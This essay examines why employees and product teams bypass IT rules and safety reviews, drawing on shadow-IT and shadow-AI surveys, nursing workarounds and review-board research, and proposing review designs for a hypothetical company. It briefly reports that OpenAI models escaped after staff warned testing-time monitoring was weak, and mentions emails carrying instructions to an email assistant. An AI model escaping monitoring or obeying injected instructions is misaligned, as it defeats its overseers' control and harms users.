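Webfuse operated openly. The faculty's documents listed its support team, whose members had official job descriptions. The IT division objected mainly to not controlling the system. Managers also worried that a shadow system can fail when the one person who understands it leaves, but Webfuse's developers had reduced this risk by documenting their work and sharing what they knew. Webfuse is only one system, and a popular one, so it can't show how often shadow IT turns out this well.

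*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works. Shortcomings in official systems appeared as a cause of shadow IT in 41% of them, poor understanding between the IT department and other staff also in 41%, and slow IT departments in 21%. Some works gave the opposite kind of cause, with 12% mentioning a lack of restrictions and 8% mentioning staff who didn't know the rules. These percentages count publications, so they don't show how often each cause operates in practice. One of the studies found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so.

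The effects described in the review are just as mixed. A third of the works discussed gains in productivity, and a third discussed risks to security or privacy. Most of this research consists of case studies and interviews, which can show why people say they adopted a tool but are poor for measuring what a rule did. In one of the few laboratory experiments, participants who used a shadow system rated the official one as no less useful than other participants did, which complicates the idea that people turn to shadow systems because the official one is bad.

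*Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) describes a vicious circle in which strict rules backfire. Employees use shadow IT because official tools or policies get in their way, the company blocks it, and the employees now face an even larger obstacle and continue in secret. Haag and Eckhardt expect this pattern and ask other researchers to test it. They also point out that shadow IT can start without an obstacle, such as when someone uses WhatsApp at work only because all their colleagues do.

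Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban usually isn't reasonable, given the benefits of shadow IT, but that strict prohibition may make more sense for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. A safety review of a powerful AI model is closer to those cases than to a faculty's course software.

### How many people use AI against the rules?

Surveys of shadow AI have been much larger. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the university researchers conducted it independently.

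Employees who used AI were asked, "At your work, how often have you…", followed by a list of behaviours. In total, 44% said they had used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines (13% "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often). Counted the same way, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI in their work, but that question doesn't mention rules, and an employee might stay quiet to get more credit for a report. The survey also found that 56% had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, which is different from defying a rule. Although the survey was anonymous, people may still have under-reported behaviour that looks bad. On the other hand, the totals include anyone who broke a rule just once, even if that was two years ago.

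The researchers collected these answers in 2024. Newer figures vary widely and come mostly from companies with something to sell. PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for managing IT failures, commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals outside IT at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Two-thirds had used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy didn't permit it. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that up to a third used AI without IT department oversight (HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the career platform Resume Now, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves (HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

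The results vary partly because the survey questions differ. Using a tool you believe is forbidden is more serious than using one the IT department doesn't oversee, and someone who brings their own tool may not be breaking any rule. In the Resume Now survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by WalkMe, another software vendor, in which 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy.

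Managers often know about unapproved use. The Journal of Accountancy describes a survey in which 57% of employees using unapproved AI tools said their direct managers knew about it and supported it. When people hide their use, strict rules are only one of the reasons they give. Digital Today reports that a third of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey said they would deliberately not tell a manager. About 30% blamed overly restrictive rules or worries about colleagues' reactions, and 29% blamed unclear rules.

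### Comparing employers with and without a ban

Gillespie and colleagues also compared AI users by their employers' policies, looking at a group of behaviours that includes uploading company information to public AI tools and breaking policy in other ways. These behaviours were most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67% of users, compared with 56% under a policy that guided its use, 38% among people unsure whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The report concludes that "outright bans may be ineffective".

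This comparison includes only people who use AI, which weakens it. An employee who obeys a ban by giving up AI isn't counted, so even if a ban led nine in ten users to stop, the breach rate among the rest could still be 67%. Some people seem to obey. Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools weren't approved or allowed. That is a small group, about 4% of all employees, but only 6% of employees reported a ban.

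What counts as a breach also depends on the policy. An employee who asks a chatbot to fix a comma breaks the rules under a ban, but one who uploads a customer list breaks no rule if there is no policy, although the survey does count the upload itself.

Bans may also follow misuse rather than cause it. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as Canale and Soulis recount. A survey taken soon after the ban would have found both the ban and a lot of misuse. Employers with strict rules may also differ in other ways, such as having more confidential data or more staff eager to try new tools.

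Another result from the same survey shows why it is risky to read these differences as cause and effect. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to use AI in inappropriate or complacent ways (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Few people would conclude that training causes misuse, and the report recommends more training. Readers should treat the result for bans with the same caution.

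Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which a ban barely changes the risk from employees' own AI tools. Such a model can show what would happen if many employees ignored a ban, but not whether they do, which is the question in dispute.

### What people say they do under a ban

Interviews can show why people hide, but not how common hiding is. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2026), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight had employers that banned generative AI completely, and five of them admitted using it in secret. Three people described using a personal laptop instead of a company one to avoid getting caught.

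These professionals had strong reasons to use AI. Many programming tools work badly with screen readers, the software that reads a screen aloud, and AI let them do work alone that used to require a sighted colleague's help. One described having to choose between using AI "behind the scenes" and being slower than everyone else. In these cases the ban caused the secrecy, because the same people would have had little reason to hide a permitted tool.

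However, eight people is a tiny sample. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. They recruited people through personal contacts and mailing lists, and most office workers would lose less by giving up AI than these participants would. The other three may have obeyed the ban, or they may not have wanted to tell an interviewer that they broke it.

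In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it credited early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Leaders elsewhere feared that a ban would move AI use to personal devices, where one said "we can't see it at all".

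Both views could be right. Staff at the organisation that blocked everything may have given up on unapproved AI, or they may be using it on their phones, and its leaders would probably give the same answer in either case. Timing may also matter. At another organisation, people were already using ChatGPT by the time a policy existed, and they kept using it. Several organisations found that approved tools reduced shadow AI but did not replace it. A rule is much easier to follow if it is introduced before people depend on a tool than if it takes the tool away, as the managers who tried to shut down parts of Webfuse discovered.

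### When total use falls and hidden use rises

A ban can reduce total use and increase hidden use at the same time. Suppose 120 of Wexcombe's employees use an unapproved chatbot, 90 of them openly and 30 in secret. The company bans it, and 75 of them stop while the other 45 continue in secret. Total use has fallen by more than 60%, but hidden use has risen by half.

Whether the ban makes the company safer depends on how much riskier a hidden user is than an open one. A colleague can warn an open user not to paste in customer data, and if something leaks, the security staff can ask the user what it was. If a hidden user carries h times the risk of an open user, the total risk is 90 + 30h before the ban and 45h after it. The ban therefore makes the company less safe only if a hidden user is more than six times as risky as an open one.

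A ban could backfire if the people who carry on despite it are those who use the chatbot most, or for the most sensitive work. But a rise in hidden use isn't enough to show that it did. The calculation also leaves out that 75 people now do some of their work more slowly, which is a real loss even if the ban makes the company safer.

Now suppose that only 20 people continue in secret. Hidden use has fallen from 30 people to 20, so the ban has reduced risk however dangerous hidden use is. But among the chatbot's remaining users, the share who hide their use has risen from 25% to 100%. Anyone who surveyed only those users would think the ban had made things worse. To avoid this mistake, a company should survey all its staff, including people who don't use AI, before and after the ban.

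### What carries over to AI launches

Some of the pressures behind shadow IT also apply to launches. A product team may have a customer waiting and face a 15-day review, when it could turn the feature on today. Once customers rely on the feature, it is harder to withdraw, so reviewers have a much better chance of stopping an unreviewed launch in its first week than in its first year.

A manager's support can mislead a team, just as it can mislead an employee who uses a chatbot. If a product director supports a launch, the team may feel that it has permission, although the director can't give approval for the reviewers. People also understate what they are doing when they fear a refusal. Cha and colleagues interviewed a professional whose workplace policy allowed only selected AI models. This person kept the description of their own use "quite generic" in case the details led to new restrictions.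 A team that does this on a scope form comes close to redescription.

A launch, however, is much harder to keep secret. One employee can use a chatbot on a phone without telling anyone, but Wexcombe's email feature needs engineers, designers, a supplier and someone to answer customers' questions, and it leaves release logs and invoices. Suppose each person who knows about an unreviewed launch has a 5% chance of mentioning it to a reviewer. If 20 people know and act independently, the chance that reviewers hear of it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Colleagues aren't fully independent, since a team can agree to keep quiet, but keeping 20 people quiet is still harder than hiding one person's chatbot use.

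PagerDuty's 66% is therefore a poor estimate of how many product teams evade review. The rate for launches is probably lower, but each case can do far more harm. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot exposes one contract, while an unreviewed email assistant could send messages for 200,000 of Wexcombe's users.

A review also differs from a ban because it can end in approval, so a team that expects to pass has a reason to wait for the decision. If a team expects reviewers to reject a dangerous idea, it may drop the idea before building it.

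Wexcombe could test whether stricter review drives launches into hiding by introducing it for a randomly chosen half of its teams and keeping the lighter review for the rest. After two quarters, each half would have had about 40 launches that met the trigger, and an auditor could check both sets against the review records. If 14 of the 40 went unreviewed under the stricter rules and four of the 40 under the lighter ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance. If the counts were eight and four, the difference could easily be due to chance, and Wexcombe would have to run the test for longer. The auditor should also compare how many launches each half made and how risky they were, in case the stricter rules led teams to drop their most dangerous plans.

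## Delay, workload, unfair treatment and deadlines as causes of evasion

Even if Wexcombe's test showed that stricter review leads teams to hide launches, the company would still have to find out why. A team may skip review because the paperwork takes too long, the rules don't fit its product, it thinks the reviewers treat it unfairly, or someone senior has promised a launch date. A shorter form would reduce the paperwork but wouldn't help a team whose vice president has already announced the launch. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from outside AI companies, and very little of it is experimental.

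### Workload and delay

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves and, as they see them, for the company. Employees comply up to a point, then become less likely to. The researchers call this limited willingness the compliance budget, and argue that a company should manage it like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

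Besides taking time, security steps burden employees in other ways. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists mental effort, interruptions to the main task, and having to start again after a step fails. She adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden anyone could measure, and that it accumulates over tasks. In one of her examples, logging in takes 30 minutes a day, or more than 32 hours a quarter. Some staff whose screens locked too quickly used a dipping bird, a toy that nods by itself, to keep the computer awake.

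Review paperwork adds up, so the review a team skips may not be the one that caused the problem. Suppose a Wexcombe engineer will put up with 20 hours of it a quarter. The security, privacy and legal forms take 18 hours in total, and the safety form, which arrives last, takes another six. The engineer skips the safety form because it came last, even if it is the most important of the four. Halving it would still leave the total at 21 hours, while removing four hours of duplicate questions from the other forms would bring the total down to 20, which the engineer would accept. Safety reviewers would have to look beyond their own form to find this.

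The compliance budget is a useful idea, but there is little evidence for it. The idea comes from employees' explanations of their own behaviour, and it can explain almost anything after the fact, since anyone who complied must have had some budget left. Wexcombe could test its prediction that teams facing several reviews in the same month skip the safety review more often than teams facing only the safety review.

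Delay is a separate problem from workload. A team might spend three hours filling in a form and then wait 15 days for a decision, unable to launch. Cutting questions from the form reduces the workload, but shortening the wait requires more reviewers or fewer reviews.

A larger interview study suggests that people who skip official security measures often care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at one multinational company. All 118 employees understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 said following the rules slowed their main work, and 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts while waiting for access. One newcomer waited about four months and got access shortly before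 leaving the team.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made protections shadow security. They resemble shadow IT, except that staff are improvising safeguards. These safeguards can be weaker than they seem. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which doesn't protect the files if someone loses the stick on the way. Managers often supported such habits, and the three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

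Eight employees said that when they reported security problems, nobody seemed to notice. Kirlappos and colleagues warn companies not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that a rule works, because people who have given up complaining may have found a way around the rule.

The participants were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, and the interviewers didn't press them to admit breaking rules, so the counts may be too low. The study is good evidence of the reasons people give, but it can't show how many would have followed the rules if IT support had been faster.

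Product teams can improvise a safety review in the same way. Wexcombe's email team might test its assistant on a few hundred messages from friends, find nothing wrong and launch it believing it is safe, without trying a stranger's email that contains instructions to the assistant. This is still evasion, but a reviewer who asks the team what it did instead of the review will learn which risks it missed and which checks it thought were worth doing when nobody required them.

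### Rules that don't fit the work

Some rules are hard to follow however much time people have. The best-documented example comes from hospitals that use barcodes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software gives a warning if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports 15 types of workaround, with 31 probable causes, from a study of five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the software's logs.

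Many of the workarounds had mundane causes. Patients chewed their wristbands or soaked them, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds, and concluded that repeating or adding rules might not reduce them.

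Nurses could bypass a scan by entering a reason. The hospitals called this an override, although it needed no leader's approval. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses bypassed the scan for 10.3% of about 308,000 medications and for 4.2% of required patient identity checks. For roughly three-quarters of the bypassed medications, the reason given was that the barcode wouldn't scan, so the hospitals couldn't tell from it whether the label or the scanner was at fault. A company that lets teams choose a reason for skipping a review from a menu will have the same trouble if one of the options is vague and easy to pick.

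Koppel and colleagues caution that these percentages don't measure how often workarounds occurred. Some of the most dangerous workarounds looked like correct use in the software's log. Nurses attached spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, clipboards and their own belts, and scanned those. The software then recorded a correct identification, though nobody had checked who was in the bed. Similarly, an auditor who counts completed safety forms can miss that teams are copying their answers from an old form that passed.

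The risks included giving medicine to the wrong patient, giving the wrong drug or dose, and recording medicine that the patient never took. Koppel and colleagues worked out which errors each workaround could cause, but didn't count actual errors or injuries. They also found that in one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 of the system's warnings apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. Abolishing the scans because nurses bypassed them would have eliminated those corrections.

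A later study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), measured workarounds directly. Observers accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals, and 62.7% of the 5,793 medication administrations they watched involved at least one workaround. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer. At that ratio, if half of administrations involved a workaround under the lighter load, about 85% would under the heavier one. Nurses' experience made no clear difference, so the workarounds weren't mainly beginners' mistakes.

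These are correlations. The four hospitals used different software and averaged from four to seven patients per nurse, so some of the apparent effect of workload may come from other differences between them. Still, workload plausibly makes a poor fit worse. For example, a nurse with seven patients may not have time to replace a chewed wristband that a nurse with four could replace.

Nurses have also used something close to redescription to avoid their duty to report errors. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, includes a study of nurses who did this by redefining what counted as an error.

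At Wexcombe, a safety form might fit some products poorly because it was written for chatbots. Teams must enter how many users will read the assistant's answers. For a team building an agent that reorganises files overnight, the only truthful answer is zero, which makes the launch look harmless. Some teams will enter zero, some will invent a number, and others will conclude that the review wasn't meant for them. Training them to fill in the form more carefully won't help, because the question is wrong for the product.

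### Unfair treatment

*The IRB Paradox* (2005), by the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher, is the best-known argument that unfair review leads to deceit. It concerns institutional review boards, the American committees that approve research on people. Researchers whose board seems arbitrary, dismissive or overzealous may feel unjustly treated. Some of them will then deceive the board, for example by leaving something out of an application, and the board will rarely find out. A board that tries too hard to protect the people in a study may therefore protect them less. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher thought that boards could prevent much of this by treating researchers fairly.

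They supported the argument with research on fairness in other workplaces, and did not measure how often researchers deceive their boards. One objection is that anyone who deceives a board has an obvious reason to call it unfair afterwards. The argument is also hard to test, because if boards rarely detect deceit, it is difficult to compare how often researchers deceive fair and unfair boards. In a 2006 survey that the two conducted with Barbara Tabachnick, 886 scientists placed high value on fair and respectful treatment by their ethics boards. The survey does not show how scientists act when they don't receive such treatment.

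Brian Martinson and colleagues came closer to testing the link in *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (2006), a survey of US scientists. Those who felt unfairly treated were more likely to report behaviour that compromised the integrity of their research. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher would predict this, but the survey covered fairness in scientists' working lives, which is much broader than their dealings with ethics boards. The finding is also only a correlation. Fierce competition for grants could make scientists feel cheated and also tempt them to cut corners, and people who have already cut corners may look for a grievance to excuse it.

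The same survey, which Martinson and colleagues published in Nature in 2005, gives a rough idea of how common evasion of ethics rules is. Of the 3,247 respondents, 7.6% admitted circumventing minor requirements for research on people within the previous three years, and 0.3% admitted ignoring major ones. Some respondents presumably did no such research, so the rates among those who did may have been higher. Fewer than half of the scientists who were sent the survey answered it, and those with the most to hide may have been the least likely to respond.

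Tom Tyler and Steven Blader's *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005) used two surveys of ordinary employees, one covering more than 4,000 people across the United States. Employees followed rules more when they saw the company's authority as legitimate and thought its values matched their own. These views were more closely related to rule-following than the rewards and punishments employees expected. They were also more common among employees who thought the company's procedures were fair. The evidence is again correlational, and employees who like their company may overrate both its fairness and their own obedience.

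Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study of employee theft is closer to an experiment. A manufacturer cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the cut at length and expressed regret, while managers at the other announced it curtly. Theft rose at both plants, but more at the one with the curt announcement. Since the pay cut was the same, the way managers treated people probably made the difference. But the study compared only two plants, which could have differed in other ways, and stealing from an employer isn't the same as skipping a safety review.

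Fairness therefore probably affects whether people follow rules, but the evidence that unfair reviewers cause product teams to evade review is indirect. Reviewers should also distinguish unfairness from strictness, because a team that is refused with reasons and a chance to appeal has been treated fairly. Wexcombe could check whether unfairness or strictness leads to evasion by tracking which teams skip their next review after a refusal. If teams given full reasons skip it as often as teams given a one-line "no", better explanations won't solve the problem.

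### Deadlines and orders from above

A team can have a short form, a sensible rule and courteous reviewers, and still skip review because someone powerful wants the product released by a certain date. Some experimental evidence suggests that targets by themselves make people less honest. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, 2004) describes an experiment in which students made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. Students with a specific target overstated their scores more often than students told to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. A word game has low stakes, but a launch team that needs one more approval to meet its date is in a similar position.

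In September 2026 the New York Times described pressure of this kind at OpenAI. According to the article, republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees who worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

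OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times article. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. In these remarks, he described the company's general practice and didn't dispute what the executives wrote.

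The Times saw the messages, so its account of the exchange is better supported than one based only on memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The exchange also doesn't prove that more monitoring would have stopped the models from escaping.

Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do. His explanation and this account may both be true, since executives who thought the model was fairly weak would have seen little danger in keeping to the schedule. But the account gives an auditor good reason to ask whether the schedule made a low estimate more attractive.

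It isn't clear that this was evasion. The employees raised their concern openly with people who had the authority to act on it, and those people chose the release date. If the executives had recorded the decision and accepted the risk in writing, it would have resembled an override. The case shows pressure to launch that was not caused by a strict review. Nobody in this account was trying to avoid a long form or a slow committee, so a faster review would not have removed the pressure.

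Some concerns about OpenAI's security are older than the 2026 models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that, the day before that story appeared, OpenAI had announced that outside researchers would join a new "security sprint". More researchers can find more weaknesses, but if a release deadline is causing those weaknesses, OpenAI also needs someone who can postpone the release when researchers find one.

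### Diagnosing the cause

An auditor who interviews only teams that skipped review will hear many complaints about delay. The auditor should also interview teams that went through review, because they may complain just as much. Earlier, Wexcombe's auditor found 90 launches in eight months that met a trigger for review, and 72 of them had review records. Suppose the auditor confirms that the other 18 had no review and compares them with 36 randomly chosen reviewed launches.

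| | 18 unreviewed launches | 36 reviewed launches |
|---|---|---|
| Team complained that review was slow | 14 (78%) | 27 (75%) |
| Someone had announced a launch date before review could start | 11 (61%) | 7 (19%) |

Almost everyone thinks review is slow, so the complaint does little to explain who skipped it. Teams that skipped review were more likely to have announced a date early, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This is still a correlation, and teams with announced dates may have the most important products and skip review for some other reason related to that importance.

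Before looking for a motive, the auditor should set aside teams that didn't know they needed a review, because those teams need clear instructions. Among the remaining teams, each cause of evasion should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence in the records | What teams say | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload or delay | Teams skip review more when they face several reviews at once or the queue is long, and abandon forms half-finished | They mention hours and waiting times, and may have run their own checks | Remove duplicate questions or add reviewers |
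| Poor fit | One kind of product accounts for most of the skipped reviews, and many teams leave the same questions blank | They can point to the question they couldn't answer | Rewrite the rule with people who build that product |
| Unfair treatment | Teams skip review after unexplained refusals, or after similar launches got different decisions | They bring up old decisions and particular reviewers | Give written reasons, make decisions consistent and allow appeals |
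| Deadlines or orders | Someone promised a date before review began, and teams skip review even when the queue is short | They name the date and the person who set it | Have leaders consult reviewers before promising a date, and record any override |

Delay and deadlines are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a 15-day delay matters most to a team with only ten days until launch. The auditor can look for launches where only one of the two was present. If teams with no fixed launch date still skip review when the queue is long, delay is a cause by itself. The deadline is the bigger problem if teams that have one skip even a two-day check.

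The interviews work best if the interviewer neither reviews launches nor disciplines staff. The interviewer can ask the team to go through the launch week by week, and listen for when review first came up and what happened next. Asking "Why did you avoid review?" may lead the team to defend itself. It helps to promise that managers will see only combined results, as Kirlappos and colleagues did, but the interviewer should say at the start that this promise doesn't cover information about a danger to users.

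People also tend to give interviewers the most respectable reason for evading review, such as that the form was too long, rather than admit that they expected to fail. The auditor can check this by having reviewers examine the product now. If they find a serious problem that the team already knew about, the length of the form probably wasn't the main reason, and shortening it would reward the team for evading review.

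A team may skip review of a launch for several reasons at once, so Wexcombe should try the remedy for the most likely one on some teams and see whether their coverage rate rises. If it adds reviewers and cuts the wait from 15 days to five, but teams with announced dates still skip review as often as before, it should next interview whoever announces the dates.

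## Changing the review so that teams use it

If delay turns out to be the cause, Wexcombe can estimate how much faster its review would have to be. A team that considers only delay skips review when the time saved exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. Suppose review takes 15 days, the chance of being caught is 10%, and the penalty is a 60-day suspension of the launch. Skipping review saves 15 days and adds an expected delay of 6 days (10% of 60), so the team skips it.

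Cutting the review to less than 6 days would reverse this, and so would raising the chance of being caught above 25%, because 25% of 60 days is 15 days. Wexcombe could also make smaller changes to both. If it cut the review to 10 days, any chance of being caught above about 17% would be enough.

The comparison assumes that the team correctly estimates its chance of being caught, that the company imposes the penalty, and that the team treats a 10% chance of losing 60 days the same as a certain loss of 6 days. It leaves out paperwork and concern for users, which leads many teams to go through review even when skipping it would save time on average.

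It also assumes that the launch would pass. Suppose the team sees a one-in-five chance of a refusal that would require 40 days of rework. That adds 8 expected days to review, so even if the review were instant, the team would expect to lose more time than the 6 days for skipping it. Faster review can bring back teams that expect to pass, but it does much less to bring back teams that expect to fail, which reviewers most need to see.

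### Time limits for reviewers

With a time limit, a team knows when it will get an answer, but the reviewers have no more hours for the work. Suppose Wexcombe has two reviewers, teams bring them 30 launches a quarter, and each launch takes one reviewer an average of 30 hours, or 3.75 working days. The reviewers are then busy 87% of the time. If launches arrive at random and some take far longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average of 15 working days from filing to decision, including 11 days of waiting for a reviewer.

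A third reviewer would cut the average to 4.7 days, short enough that skipping review would no longer be worthwhile. If teams then brought back ten launches a quarter that used to skip review, the average would rise to 7 days and skipping would be worthwhile again. Wexcombe would have to hire a fourth reviewer to bring the average down to 4.3 days. A company that persuades teams to return has to plan for the extra work. The queue may also grow as AI writes more code. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the pressure this puts on the people who check code.

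One time limit won't suit every launch. A finance employee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approval could take over a year, with several checkpoints that each took three to seven weeks. Wexcombe might allow two days for simple launches and ten for complex ones.

Time limits can make reviewers careless. The US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs since the 1990s. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency's staff disputed the data, and the drugs decided at the last minute may have been the harder cases. Wexcombe could check for the same pattern by comparing launches that reviewers approved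 on the last day with similar launches they approved earlier. Reviewers can also get around a limit by pausing it with a new question each time it is about to expire, so the company should allow them only one pause.

When reviewers miss the time limit, the simplest rule is to treat the launch as approved. This is reasonable for a launch that can do little harm and the team can undo, such as larger text. The same rule would be dangerous for the email feature, because a team could get approval by filing in the reviewers' busiest week. A late decision on that feature should go to a named executive, who can lend the reviewers more staff, extend the limit with a written reason, or record an override.

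### Advice, rulings, release tools and appeals

Reviewers can also save a team time by talking to it before it files anything. Changing the email feature so that it drafts emails instead of sending them takes an afternoon while the feature is still a sketch. Several people interviewed by Hadley and colleagues stressed involving the board from the planning stage. But a team may stay away if it thinks a conversation will start a 15-day review, so Wexcombe should promise that asking for advice doesn't open a formal case. As with confidential interviews, the promise can't cover an immediate danger to users.

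Informal advice can later be described as approval, especially if the team told the reviewers only the mildest version of its plan. A two-line note of what the reviewers heard, ending with "this is not an approval", helps to prevent that. Reviewers who helped design a feature may also find it hard to reject, so someone else should handle the formal review. If the advice is late, the team can keep designing, but the delay doesn't give it permission to launch. The company should still count late answers, because teams will soon stop asking for advice if they rarely get an answer.

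Published scope rulings are faster still, because a team that finds its own case among them doesn't need to talk to anyone. They fail when teams copy the wording of a ruling made for a different product. If no ruling fits and the scope officer misses the one-day limit, the launch should count as needing review, and the review period should start from the day the team filed. This way, the officer's delay doesn't set the team back or let the launch skip review.

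Wexcombe could also build review into the software that teams already use for releases, so that nobody can switch a feature on for customers until its approval is recorded. This stops teams from skipping review because they forgot. Ten of the 17 people in Hadley and colleagues' study named integration with existing bodies or methods as important to success, more than any other factor. Three described board meetings timed to fit the release process. One organisation had required every developer to present to its board in person, but switched to written review when the meetings became too hard to schedule.

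A lock in the release software acts late, when a redesign is expensive, and it misses anything released another way, such as a launch on a partner's computers. Teams in a hurry may also use the emergency route meant for outages, so someone should check every emergency release within a day or two. If reviewers are late, the lock should keep blocking release to customers while the team continues testing on made-up emails, and the executive responsible for late decisions should get an automatic alert.

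Finally, teams need a way to appeal a refusal as an alternative to bypassing the reviewers. Appeals should go to a panel of people who neither made the decision nor are responsible for the launch date, and the panel should answer in writing. The appeals process fails if the panel gives way whenever a senior manager asks, or if it never overturns a refusal. If the panel overturns 11 of the 12 refusals that teams appeal in a year, either the reviewers are too strict or the panel is too weak, and someone should read the cases to find out which. A refusal should stand during an appeal. If the panel misses its deadline, the case should pass to the chief executive, who can uphold the refusal or record an override.

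### What product managers do by themselves

Wexcombe could shorten the queue without hiring anyone if teams did more of the review themselves. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) examines the precautions people take when they use generative AI in their work or build it into products. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product roles, most of them in the United States, Britain and Canada.

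About 80% of the survey respondents reported taking at least one precaution. The most common was protecting data privacy (47%), followed by taking a course on responsible AI (43%) and asking about a model's data or limitations (38%). Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had attacked one to find its weaknesses. One person can read a supplier's privacy terms without asking permission or delaying anything, while audits and attacks need specialists, tools and a manager's support.

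Support from above was associated with more of every kind of precaution. In companies with a policy on generative AI, the odds that a respondent had done attack testing were 14 times as high as in the study's comparison group. At that ratio, a 5% chance would become about 43%. Clear incentives were also associated with audits and attack testing, but their link with protecting privacy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

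The interviews suggest why many people did little. One product manager said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another complained that promotions depend on releasing products. Most of those interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards set by their leaders, though other staff often see product managers as the people who decide whether a product is released. In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looks like.

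These behaviours are self-reported, and the study didn't cover evading review. Only half of the survey respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Careful companies may both write policies and do more testing, in which case the policies don't cause the testing. Google funded the research. Even so, the results suggest a sensible way to divide the work. Wexcombe's email team can list what data its feature reads, but the reviewers should supply the specialist who writes the malicious test emails.

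One interviewee described a company tool in which the product manager enters each data request, its licence terms and how the data was collected. Once the request is approved, its number goes into the product's record, where security or compliance staff can check it later.

### Is approval by colleagues enough?

A more radical proposal is to replace outside reviewers with approval by teammates. Its supporters often cite DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* compared organisations where an outside board or senior manager had to approve significant changes with those that had no such process. Respondents whose organisations required this approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

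DORA measures performance partly by how often and how quickly teams release software, so this result partly reflects the time approval takes. But DORA also found no evidence that outside approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that break or degrade a service and need fixing. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that these batches fail more.

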